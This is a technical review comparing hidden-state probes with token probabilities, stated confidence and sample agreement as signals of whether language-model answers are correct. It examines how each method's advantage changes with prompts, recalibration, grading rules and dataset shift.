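In the *Legible Failures* experiment (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, for instance "baker: paint". After 64 random tokens, the model has to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change with every prompt, so the model can't answer from stored knowledge and has to find the right pair in the prompt.

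The probe here predicts the action word itself, not whether the model's answer is correct. Ravulapalli and colleagues turn its prediction into a score for the model's answer:

c = k if the probe and the model give the same word, and c = −k if they give different words,

where k is the probe's confidence in its own word. If the model answers "wash" while the probe gives "paint" a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.9. The advantage is the AUROC of c minus the AUROC of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits.

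Disagreement between the probe and the model is useful because the activations often contain the right word when the model produces a wrong one. When the model was wrong, the probe chose the right word more often than random choice among the eight words would, by an average of 20 percentage points over 14 models. The probe's confidence alone is much less useful, since a probe can be very sure of the right word while the model gives the wrong one. Over 16 models, the probe's confidence beat the model's own confidence by only 0.003 in AUROC, while the disagreement score beat it by 0.079.

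To test transfer, Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a probe for each of six models, then left it unchanged while they varied the prompts' nouns and action words, the style of the distracting text, or the amount of interference.

| Advantage in AUROC | OLMo-2-7B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.018 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
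| New words | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.110 |
| New text style | 0.163 | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| New amount | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| New words and style | 0.177 | 0.103 | 0.059 | 0.095 | −0.081 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| New amount and style | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.100 | −0.149 | 0.069 | 0.073 |

The probe's mean advantage across the three single changes is 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136), and it is positive for every model. With two changes at once, the mean falls to about 0.07. The probe keeps an advantage in five of the six models, but in OLMoE the advantage drops from barely above zero to well below it.

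The figure for new words is hard to interpret because the paper describes a probe with one output for each action word it was trained on, and doesn't explain how such a probe handles other words.

The transfer test compares the probe only with the gap between the top two logits. The entropy of the model's output probabilities is a stronger baseline that covers all possible words and needs no training. In the 16-model test, the disagreement score beat entropy by only 0.025, and the 95% interval included zero. The transfer test therefore doesn't show whether the probe would also stay ahead of entropy on changed prompts.

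### How demanding the tests were

| Experiment | What changed | Competing score | What was compared on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | News source and date, sometimes with no articles | Raw stated confidence | Calibration |
| Verdicts on code | Programming language or benchmark | Probability of Yes or No | Ranking |
| Recall from the prompt | Words, distracting text or both | Gap between top two logits | Ranking |

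None of these changes is as large as the move from summaries to short questions in ProbeDrift. The prompts in the recall experiment keep the same structure throughout. In forecasting, the main test set already differs from the training data in date and source. The training articles come from outlets such as Forbes and CNN, and the test articles come from five others, including Al Jazeera. The separate Al Jazeera test therefore differs less from the main test than its out-of-domain label suggests. Sky Sports is a bigger change because its questions come without the news articles that usually help the model. The largest of these changes is the switch of benchmark in the code experiment, where the ordinary probe loses to confidence on verdicts with both models.

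Some of the strongest alternatives to the probe were also missing or weak in these experiments. The forecasting comparison has no token-probability score, although sequence probability was the hardest score to beat in ProbeDrift. The code experiment includes token probabilities, but they rank gpt-oss's verdicts little better than chance, so the probe can lose much of its accuracy and still keep a clear lead.

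## How measurement choices change which method wins

A probe's lead depends on the score it is compared with, and that score can depend on details that many papers barely mention. For token probabilities, one such detail is the text before the answer. Kim and Kang measured its effect by changing only that text.

### The same answer after two prompts

Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt to ask five open-weight models for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and its grade. Then they put the same answer after different prompts and computed its length-normalized sequence probability each time.

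Suppose a model wrongly answers York to the question about the first UK city of culture, with a stated confidence of 0.85. In the bare prompt, the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the reply begins with York. In the confidence prompt, the message asks for a brief guess and a probability in a fixed format, and the reply begins with "Guess:" and then York. The answer and the stated confidence are the same in both cases, and only the probability of the word York can differ.

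These are averages over 20 combinations of the five models with TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU:

| | Stated confidence | Sequence probability, bare prompt | Sequence probability, confidence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | – | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of sequence probability barely changes between the two prompts because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The scores are too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare prompt and too high in all 20 after the confidence prompt. Scores that are too high hurt calibration less where the model is usually right. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and sequence probability changes by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size after the bare prompt (0.304). The method with the better ECE changes in 8 of the 20 combinations,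 and the 95% intervals support all eight reversals.

The gap in AUROC changes by 0.189, more than its original size of 0.145. Sequence probability ranks answers better after the confidence prompt in all 20 combinations. The better method changes in 8 of them, and in 5 more if we ignore the uncertainty of the estimates. A change in AUROC means the prompt alters the order of the answers, not just the level of their scores.

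Most of the change comes from telling the model to answer briefly. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, adding this instruction to the plain question raises the average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. The instruction probably helps because chat models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so the single word York has a low probability as the start of a reply, even when the model's confidence in that answer is high. Asking for a probability does little or nothing to improve the ranking.

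The large shift therefore depends on starting from a plain question. When the starting prompt already asks for a brief answer, switching to the confidence prompt changes the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no clear reversals. The effect also nearly disappears on multiple-choice questions for four of the five models. But it is at least as large in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models.

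### A probe against one token-probability score

The study matters for papers that compare a probe with a single token-probability score, even though it tested no probes itself. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 on a set of answers would beat the average sequence probability by 0.13 after the bare prompt but lose to it by 0.06 after the confidence prompt, even with the same probe and the same answers.

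Activations also depend on the preceding text, so the probe's result might change with the prompt. Testing this would require running a probe on the same answers after different prompts. Kim and Kang also left out models that reason before they answer, so their results don't explain why token probabilities did so badly in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

Published comparisons differ on this choice. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found that nine read the token-based or sampled score under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six under one that did. Four of the 15 descriptions didn't fully state the prompt and the position of the answer. Their checklist asks researchers to report these details:

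| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Source of the answer | The prompt and sampling method that produced it |
| Answer scored | Confirmation that the score and the grade refer to the model's own answer, not the reference answer |
| Text before the answer | The full prompt, including the chat format, and where the answer begins |
| Token probabilities | How the study combines them |
| Correctness | The grading rule and the answer format |
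| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE |
| ECE | The estimator and its bins |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap, naming a better method only where the interval excludes zero |
| Answers supplied by the researcher | Their source and exact wording |

No prompt is neutral, according to Kim and Kang, so the choice of prompt should depend on how the score will be used. If the score determines whether a system shows its own answer, the probability should be measured under the prompt that produced that answer.

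### Stated confidence depends on how the researcher asks

Stated confidence varies with an answer's wording. When Kim and Kang gave models two accepted versions of the same correct answer, the models' average confidence differed by 0.152. Replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one lowered average confidence by only 0.056.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to express confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing.

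If these requests measured the same thing, they should rank the answers similarly. Before the experiment, the researchers set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for agreement. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer.

Low correlations with the numbers are partly unavoidable, because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher and so left little to rank. The decisions to pass are harder to excuse. With a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

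p − 2 · (1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated 90 or more. These are small models from one older family, so the inconsistency may be weaker in current systems.

### Three scores on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. They had usable stated confidence for 1,166 test questions but sampling scores for 2,451. When they measured each method on all the questions it covered, the ECEs were too close to separate. They then kept only the 842 questions with all three scores:

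| | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and higher is better. The methods rank in the opposite order by Brier score and by ECE. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the base rate of 28%. Assigning 0.28 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031, and the probe improved on it by 0.050. The probe's disadvantage in ECE also almost disappears with ten bins instead of 15.

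Ghosh and colleagues trained this atypical probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer is correct. They also recalibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set, so part of the resolution may come from information about which sets are hard. None of this tests transfer to unfamiliar data.

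### The same labels for every method

A fair comparison lets the probe's rivals use the labelled answers on which the probe trains. Otherwise, part of its lead may come from having seen the base rate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied whether people and models can catch each other's mistakes, and compared confidence scores for Qwen3.5-9B before and after Platt scaling:

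| | ECE, raw | ECE, recalibrated | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |

The linear probe has the better ECE at first, but recalibration reverses the ranking. The probe still has the better Brier score afterwards, so its advantage can't come only from how its confidence is scaled.

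The recalibration method has to suit the error. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted each method on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. In one striking case, Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, while temperature scaling only cut it to 0.302. A probe that beats temperature-scaled confidence may therefore have beaten a poorly recalibrated baseline.

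An invented example shows why even good recalibration may fail on a new dataset. On every dataset, a model states a confidence of 0.95 for 60% of its answers and 0.80 for the rest. On the trivia questions used to train the probe, the answers given at 0.95 are right 70% of the time and those given at 0.80 are right 40% of the time, so recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.80 with 0.40.

| | New trivia | Hard new data | Easy new data |
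|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model states 0.95 | 67% | 30% | 95% |
| Right when the model states 0.80 | 44% | 10% | 85% |
| ECE, raw stated confidence | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| ECE, recalibrated on training trivia | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

If the probe has an ECE of 0.02 on new trivia, recalibration shrinks its lead from 0.29 to 0.01. On the hard data, the recalibrated scores are still far too high, and on the easy data, recalibration badly miscalibrates scores that were nearly right. This happens because the frequencies from trivia no longer hold, although the model uses the numbers exactly as before. The recalibration map that Xi and colleagues fitted on TriviaQA fell short on other factual questions for the same reason.

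A calibration map fitted under one prompt can fail under another. Kim and Kang fitted isotonic maps to the sequence probabilities of answers after one prompt, then applied them to the probabilities of the same answers after a different prompt. They tested two prompts in both directions, and the Brier score was 0.124 higher in one direction and 0.149 higher in the other than with maps fitted to the prompt being tested.

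### No labels from the new data

When methods are compared on unfamiliar data, none of them should use correctness labels from those data. This rules out using the labels to train a probe, to choose its layer, token or direction (as Orgad and colleagues did), to set a cut-off, to fit a recalibration map, or to choose the prompt for sequence probability. Average AUROC ranged from 0.549 to 0.759 across the eight prompt versions that Kim and Kang tried, so picking the best one after seeing the results could be a large advantage.

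A probe trained on the new data can serve as a reference, as long as it isn't one of the methods being compared. A user may have plenty of unlabelled answers, unlike labelled ones, so a method can use them if the others can too.

### Three metrics and no missing answers

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score are best reported together because none is enough on its own. For example, ECE can favour an overconfident method when the test is easy.

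Researchers should also report AUROC after recalibration. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order of answers unchanged, as it did in all 22 model and task pairs in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Binned calibration can give many answers the same score, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that it made the ranking worse.

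ECE should also be computed separately for each dataset. Shi and colleagues fitted a calibration map on a mixture of datasets and applied it to scores from commercial models. The ECEs were 0.04 to 0.09 on the pooled answers but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. The pooled ECE is lower because scores that are too high on one dataset offset scores that are too low on another.

Answers without a usable stated score must also be counted, because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are right, and the model gives no readable confidence for 200, of which only 20 are right. Dropping those 200 raises accuracy to 60%. If stated confidence averages 0.80, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 just because the model failed to follow the format. Kim and Kang dropped such answers, which left only 26% of Llama-3-8B's answers in their version with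 a 0–100 scale.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead replaces each missing confidence score with the model's average stated confidence. This keeps every answer in the test but can't help rank the answers that had no score. The clearest report would give the share of missing scores, a result with the missing scores filled in, and a result on only the answers that every method scored.

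### More than one way of grading

The grades need a second source because a probe learns from them. If the grader marks down long answers, the probe can learn to do the same, which improves its results when the same grader marks the test. Token probabilities and stated confidence aren't trained on the grades, so they can share the grader's bias only by coincidence.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) checked automatic graders against four human annotators on 450 answers. Language-model judges and AlignScore agreed most closely with the annotators. Many word-overlap measures did poorly, and some depended heavily on the chosen cut-off between right and wrong answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that a researcher could raise a preferred method's rank just by choosing a grading rule that favours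 it.

Adding a grader similar to the first does little to check a result. Stacey and colleagues report in ProbeDrift that AlignScore, exact match and a word-overlap measure gave closely matching results, while a language-model judge made the middle-layer probe look more robust. The effect of a grading rule can also depend on other choices, such as the prompt. Switching to exact match changed Kim and Kang's gap in ECE by 0.181 after the bare prompt but by only 0.005 after the confidence prompt. Exact match accepts fewer answers, which lowers measured accuracy and brings it closer to scores that were too low.

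A small human check can reveal which way a grader errs. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 grades and found five mistakes. In all five, the grader had rejected a correct mathematics answer because of its formatting.

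## Why the probe's lead shrinks or reverses

Even in a fair comparison, a probe that beat the other methods on the dataset it was trained on can lose to them on another. Some causes leave the probe's ranking of answers intact, so a few labelled answers are enough to correct its probabilities, but others require a new probe. Sometimes the competing score's performance has changed more than the probe's.

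### A different base rate

Bayes' rule splits the odds that an answer is correct into two factors:

P(correct | h) / P(wrong | h) = [P(h | correct) / P(h | wrong)] · [π / (1 − π)],

where h is the activation vector and π the base rate. Under label shift, only the second factor changes, so the probe's odds can be corrected by multiplying them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

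new odds = old odds · [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

Suppose a probe is trained on data where the model is right 73% of the time, then used on new data where the model is right only 27% of the time. It gives a new answer a score of 0.70, which is odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The base-rate odds have fallen from 2.70 to 0.37, a ratio of 0.137. Adjusting for this change multiplies the answer's odds by 0.137, giving odds of 0.32 and a score of about 0.24. In a linear probe, this is the same as lowering the bias b by about 2.

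The correction needs only a rough estimate of the new base rate. If 27 of 100 marked answers are right, a 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 18% to 36%. The corrected score would then lie between 0.16 and 0.33, which is imprecise but much better than 0.70.

The accuracies in this example are nearly the same as those of the trivia probe on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions. That probe needed no correction, however, because its average score had already fallen as much as accuracy had. Correcting it would have lowered a score of 0.27 to 0.05.

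In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time about well-known people and 10% of the time about obscure ones. Well-known people make up 79% of the training questions but only 21% of the new ones, so accuracy falls from 73% to 27%. If the activations show which kind of person a question is about, the probe learns to give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which remain right on the new questions. If they don't, the probe can do no better than give every answer 0.73. Its ECE on the new questions is then 0.46, an error that the correction would remove. The same change in the data is therefore covariate shift for the first probe, which stays calibrated because it can detect why accuracy fell, and label shift for the second, which can't.

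The average score helps to tell the two situations apart. Under pure label shift, right answers keep their average score s̄_right and wrong answers keep theirs, s̄_wrong. If accuracy changes by d, the overall average therefore changes by

d · (s̄_right − s̄_wrong),

which is less than the change in accuracy. For a calibrated score, the difference in brackets equals the variance of the scores divided by π(1 − π). The trivia probe's results on EntityQuestions put it at about 0.5. Pure label shift would then have lowered the average score by only 0.23, half of the actual fall, so it can't be what happened there.

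A developer can compare the probe's average score on the new data with the accuracy on a small labeled sample. If the two agree, the base-rate correction would only make the probe's scores less accurate.

The same reasoning applies to the judges. They were more accurate on RewardBench, but that can explain the probe's own error there only if the activations didn't reflect that the verdicts had become easier. Radharapu and colleagues didn't test whether this was the case.

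### An offset or a new direction

A linear probe computes the log-odds w·h + b. If every activation vector moves by the same amount δ, every log-odds value moves by w·δ:

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ.

If w·δ is 1.5, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.53. The probabilities are now far too high, but the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged. A change in base rate produces the same symptom, and refitting b corrects both.

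Only the part of δ that lies along w affects the probe. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has 1/64 of its length along any given w, since √4,096 is 64. Activations can therefore move a long way from the training data with little effect on the probe. A method such as Hybrid Back-Off, which gives the probe less weight as that distance grows, will then discount a probe that still works. Real shifts aren't random, however, and even a small one can do a lot of damage if it lies along w.

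An offset preserves the ranking only if it is the same for every answer. Suppose a test mixes two languages and the offset of 1.5 affects only one of them. A wrong answer in that language rises from 0.20 to 0.53 and now ranks above a right answer in the other language with a score of 0.50. The pooled AUROC falls, although the probe ranks answers within each language as well as before.

A change in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones is more serious. Suppose the right answers' activations scatter around one centre and the wrong answers' around another, equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1. If m is the distance between the centres and θ the angle between w and the line joining them, then

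AUROC = Φ(m · cos θ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With m = 2, this gives:

| Angle between the old weights and the new direction | 0° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, old probe | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, refitted probe | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

No increasing recalibration map can repair the old probe's ranking.

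The signal can also weaken without changing direction. If the distance between the centres shrinks from 2 to 1, the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.76, the same as when the direction turns by 60° with the distance still at 2. Refitting the probe on the new data distinguishes the two cases, because the AUROC recovers to 0.92 if the direction has turned but stays at 0.76 if the signal has weakened.

An offset fits two of the earlier results, the French probe's on Qwen's Spanish answers and the trivia probe's on MATH-500, because in both the ranking held up better than the probabilities. No probe trained on problems like those in MATH-500 is available for comparison, so some loss of direction is possible there too.

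A change in the signal's direction best explains the results on ProbeDrift's short answers, since predictions still worked when Stacey and colleagues refitted them on each dataset. It also best explains the results for the probe trained on French and tested on Qwen's Japanese answers, and for probes trained on trivia and tested on GSM8K arithmetic problems, because probes trained on matching data did much better. On BigCodeBench's programming tasks, however, even a matching probe was close to chance with gpt-oss, so the signal itself was weak. The RewardBench result can't be assigned to either explanation without an AUROC for the probe.

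### Familiar wording

A direction can fail to transfer because the probe learned a shortcut, such as topic, difficulty, length or familiar phrasing. For example, if right answers in the training data tend to be short, part of w may measure length, and that part will distort the probe's scores on a dataset where long answers are right as often as short ones.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed how true and false statements were written without changing their meaning. They added typos and punctuation, put the words in the inverted order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with a linear probe, a three-layer network and P(True).

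They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is one divided by its length-normalized sequence probability. A model gives a low probability to text unlike its training data, so such text has a high perplexity. They checked this with OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and found that perplexity closely followed how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

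With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and simple statements of fact, the linear probe, the network and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. All three got worse as perplexity rose. P(True) declined fastest, with a standardized slope of −0.64, compared with −0.46 for the network and −0.43 for the linear probe. The network's results also declined on the three other question sets tested, including on MMLU questions that the model answers correctly.

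The order may differ with other models. Among the Llama models, the network declined much more steeply at 70 billion parameters than at smaller sizes, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for every version of the statements, so their results show how strong the signal is, but not how well a fixed probe transfers. Unfamiliar wording weakened the signal for both the probes and P(True), so it can't by itself explain why one overtakes the other. Some of the decline may also come from lost meaning, since a typo in a name can make a statement impossible to judge and machine translation makes mistakes. Translation lowered AUROC considerably even though it hardly raised perplexity.

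Negation gave a different result. Haller and colleagues reversed the truth of statements by negating them, for example changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is not in France". New probes trained on the negated statements worked about as well as before. They contrast this with earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. The activations still contained the signal, so the earlier failure must have come from the direction the probes had learned.

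### Length and other clues in the text

The best way to check whether a probe relies on a shortcut is to compare it with a baseline that uses the same labels but has no access to the activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems. In one comparison, a rule based only on length did better than the probes.

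The task was to find the step at which a wrong solution had gone beyond rescue. To label the steps, the researchers restarted the model from points along its working, usually 8 or 16 times from each point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If p̂_t is that success rate after step t, the best rate still to come is

V*_t = max p̂_s over all s ≥ t,

and the failing step is the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. A solution that starts well, makes a sign error and then builds on the mistake would have a high V* before the error and a V* near zero afterwards.

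The length rule ignores the content of the solution. For a solution of L steps, it predicts

t = round(f · (L − 1)),

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, it would choose step 15 of a 21-step solution. This works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, with a median position 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step. With the 4B model, the length rule was correct 46.9% of the time, and the probe, a small transformer trained on the activations to predict the step, was correct 46.3% of the time. The probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. With the 8B model, the rule was correct 50.3% of the time, and a probe trained on success rates was correct 42.9% of the time.

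Despite these figures, the activations may contain information beyond length. The average of five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. The labels are also based on few restarts, so Subhnil and colleagues suspect that label noise hides some of what the probes detect.

Activations were more useful for telling right solutions from wrong ones, but much of the information was again available without them. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 with both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retraced its work, reached 0.78 with the 4B model and 0.77 with the 8B model, about nine tenths of the probe's advantage over chance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. After the researchers removed the influence of length, difficulty, problem source and answer format,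 the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 with the 4B model and 0.72 with the 8B model.

These tests show that a probe could use shortcuts, but not whether relying on them makes it fail on data from another distribution, because none of the tests used such data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a text classifier on trivia, and it lost most of its advantage on other questions. This suggests that relying on shortcuts can make a probe fail, although the probe itself still performed well on several of those other questions.

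Subhnil and colleagues also found that a probe's success depends on the kind of error. With the 8B model, the probe missed 47% of the wrong solutions that another attempt might have fixed, giving them a score of 0.5 or more, and 80% of those where the model never had a realistic chance. If the second kind makes up a larger share of the errors in a new dataset, the probe will miss more errors overall, even if it handles each kind as well as before. If these were the only two kinds, the probe would miss 54% of all errors when the second kind made up one in five, and 73% when it made up four in five. Nobody has tested how much of the published losses come from such a change in the mix, but it would lower AUROC even without any offset or new direction within either kind.

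### Fitting to a single dataset

Transfer can fail even if the fitted part never touches the activations. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* provides a good comparison, because it applies the same procedure to token probabilities and to hidden states. The method, BASC, needs no marked answers:

1. Sample two responses to each question and record whether their final answers agree.
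2. Take a score for the first response.
3. Fit an isotonic map from this score to the chance of agreement, and use the result as the confidence.

The BASC-TP version uses the length-normalized probability of the whole response as its score. The BASC-L score comes from a linear probe that takes the last token's hidden state as input and was trained on other questions to predict agreement. The study tested both on nine reasoning models and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath.

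| ECE, mathematics | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities (no fitting) | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted map (BASC-TP) | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| Hidden-state probe with a fitted map (BASC-L) | 0.046 | 0.095 |

The error of the raw probabilities stays level because nothing is fitted and the test datasets are the same in both columns. The fitted map more than halves that error on the dataset it was fitted on but increases it on the other one. The hidden-state version also loses most of its advantage on the other dataset, but it still has slightly lower error than the raw probabilities.

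The study suggests that token probability relates to agreement differently on the two datasets. Average accuracy also differs, at 91% on GSM8K and 78% on PolyMath, so a change in base rate may be part of the problem. The maps also predict agreement rather than correctness, and a model can repeat the same mistake. This adds some error on any dataset, but it can't explain why a map works on one dataset and fails on the other unless the link between agreement and correctness also changes.

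Fitting can still help after a shift. Among three sets of factual and science questions, the raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.290, the map fitted on another set lowered it to 0.180, and the hidden-state version reached 0.157. The raw probabilities were so far off that even a poorly matched correction improved them. In mathematics they were better calibrated to begin with, so the wrong map could easily make them worse.

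ProbeDrift found a more severe case of the same weakness: a network trained on token probabilities fell below chance on another task. Part of the apparent weakness of hidden states therefore affects any method fitted to a single dataset. A developer can detect this problem before deployment by holding out whole datasets during validation.

### When the rival changes

Sequence probability stays level in ProbeDrift only because the test sets are fixed. Once the test data themselves change, it can fall a long way. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, measured this for a model that picks out the people, organizations and places named in a text. They finetuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 1,000 sentences from company filings in the United States. They then tested it on 299 other sentences from filings, 300 from financial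 news and 300 tweets on general topics. The AUROCs measure how well each score separates correctly extracted names from errors:

| AUROC | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, length-normalized | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Probability of the name's own tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

Sequence probability was the best of the three measures on filings but the worst on both kinds of new text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.5 throughout, so it was not usable as a probability. Agreement among samples had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12, but its most confident answers were often wrong on both kinds of new text.

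Zheng and colleagues point to the output format. The model writes its results in JSON, a format full of brackets, quotation marks and fixed labels. It gives these tokens a probability near 1 whatever the text is about, which masks its uncertainty about the name itself.

Dilution pushes all the scores closer to 1, but it can change their order only if some outputs are more diluted than others. Suppose one output has 18 structural tokens with probability 1 and two name tokens with probability 0.3 each. Its length-normalized probability is 0.09^(1/20), or 0.89. Another output has only six such structural tokens, and its two name tokens have probability 0.5 each. It scores 0.25^(1/8), or 0.84, which is lower than the first output's score even though its name is more certain.

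This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the format was the same for filings, where sequence probability did best. Tweets contain about twice as many names per sentence as filings, and one score for the whole output can't distinguish between those names. But news sentences contain hardly more names than filings, and the AUROC fell on news too. The researchers didn't test the explanation by changing the format.

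Finetuning also specialized this model in one domain, so its token probabilities were somewhat like a score fitted to that domain. The drop may be smaller for a model that hasn't specialized. In a single run with a model three times as large, sequence probability fell from 0.764 on filings to 0.720 on news and 0.637 on tweets. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a hidden-state probe, so their experiment can't show whether one would have done as well.

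Other confidence measures can become better or worse calibrated when the dataset changes. In the judge experiment, Radharapu and colleagues also used agreement among ten sampled verdicts as a confidence measure. From JudgeBench to RewardBench, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.204 to 0.033 with J1 Llama 70B but rose from 0.124 to 0.251 with J1 Qwen 32B. A probe whose error stayed the same could therefore have lost its lead with the Llama judge and gained one with the Qwen judge.

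Token probability, which needs no training, is also useful as a control. On the eight other sets of claims that Srey and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B's token probability lost about as much AUROC as the probe did, with scores ranging from 0.59 on books to 0.70 on films. The new claims were evidently harder to rank, or their labels less accurate, which may also explain most of the probe's drop. With Qwen3-8B, only the probe got worse, which suggests that it failed to transfer to the new claims. The comparison assumes that harder data affect both scores equally, but it takes no extra work and can keep a developer from blaming the probe for a difficult test.

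### The cases side by side

The table lists the main comparisons and the most likely cause of each result. "Tested" means an experiment isolated the cause, for example by training a second probe on matching data. Such a probe can show that the direction has changed, but not why. "Inferred" means the cause fits the figures but other explanations remain possible.

| What changed | Scores compared | Metric | Better on the new data | Likeliest cause | Evidence |
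|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill to another, such as trivia to arithmetic | Probe, lowest answer logit | AUROC | Logit in most pairs | New direction | Tested |
| Up to 41 training datasets to an unseen task | Probe, self-evaluation | Accuracy | Probe | Broad training | Tested |
| Other datasets and tasks to short answers | Probe, sequence probability | PRR | Sequence probability | New direction | Tested |
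| Other datasets and tasks to long answers | Probe, sequence probability | PRR | Probe, though near chance | Sequence probability depends on wording | Inferred |
| Biographies to other topics, Qwen3-8B | Probe, token probability | AUROC | Token probability | Failed transfer | Inferred |
| Judging tasks to JudgeBench | Probe, stated confidence | ECE | Probe | Base rate close to that in training | Inferred |
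| Judging tasks to RewardBench | Probe, stated confidence | ECE | Stated confidence | High accuracy suits high confidence | Inferred |
| Trivia to other facts | Probe, stated confidence | ECE, AUROC | Probe | Activations reflect difficulty | Inferred |
| Trivia to school arithmetic | Probe, stated confidence | Capability Brier | Stated confidence | High accuracy suits high confidence | Inferred |
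| Trivia to school arithmetic | Probe, stated confidence | AUROC | About even | New direction | Tested |
| French to five other languages | Probe, sequence probability | AUROC | Sequence probability, narrowly | New direction, mostly in distant languages | Tested |
| French to five other languages | Probe, sequence probability | ECE | Probe | Sequence probability on the wrong scale | Inferred |
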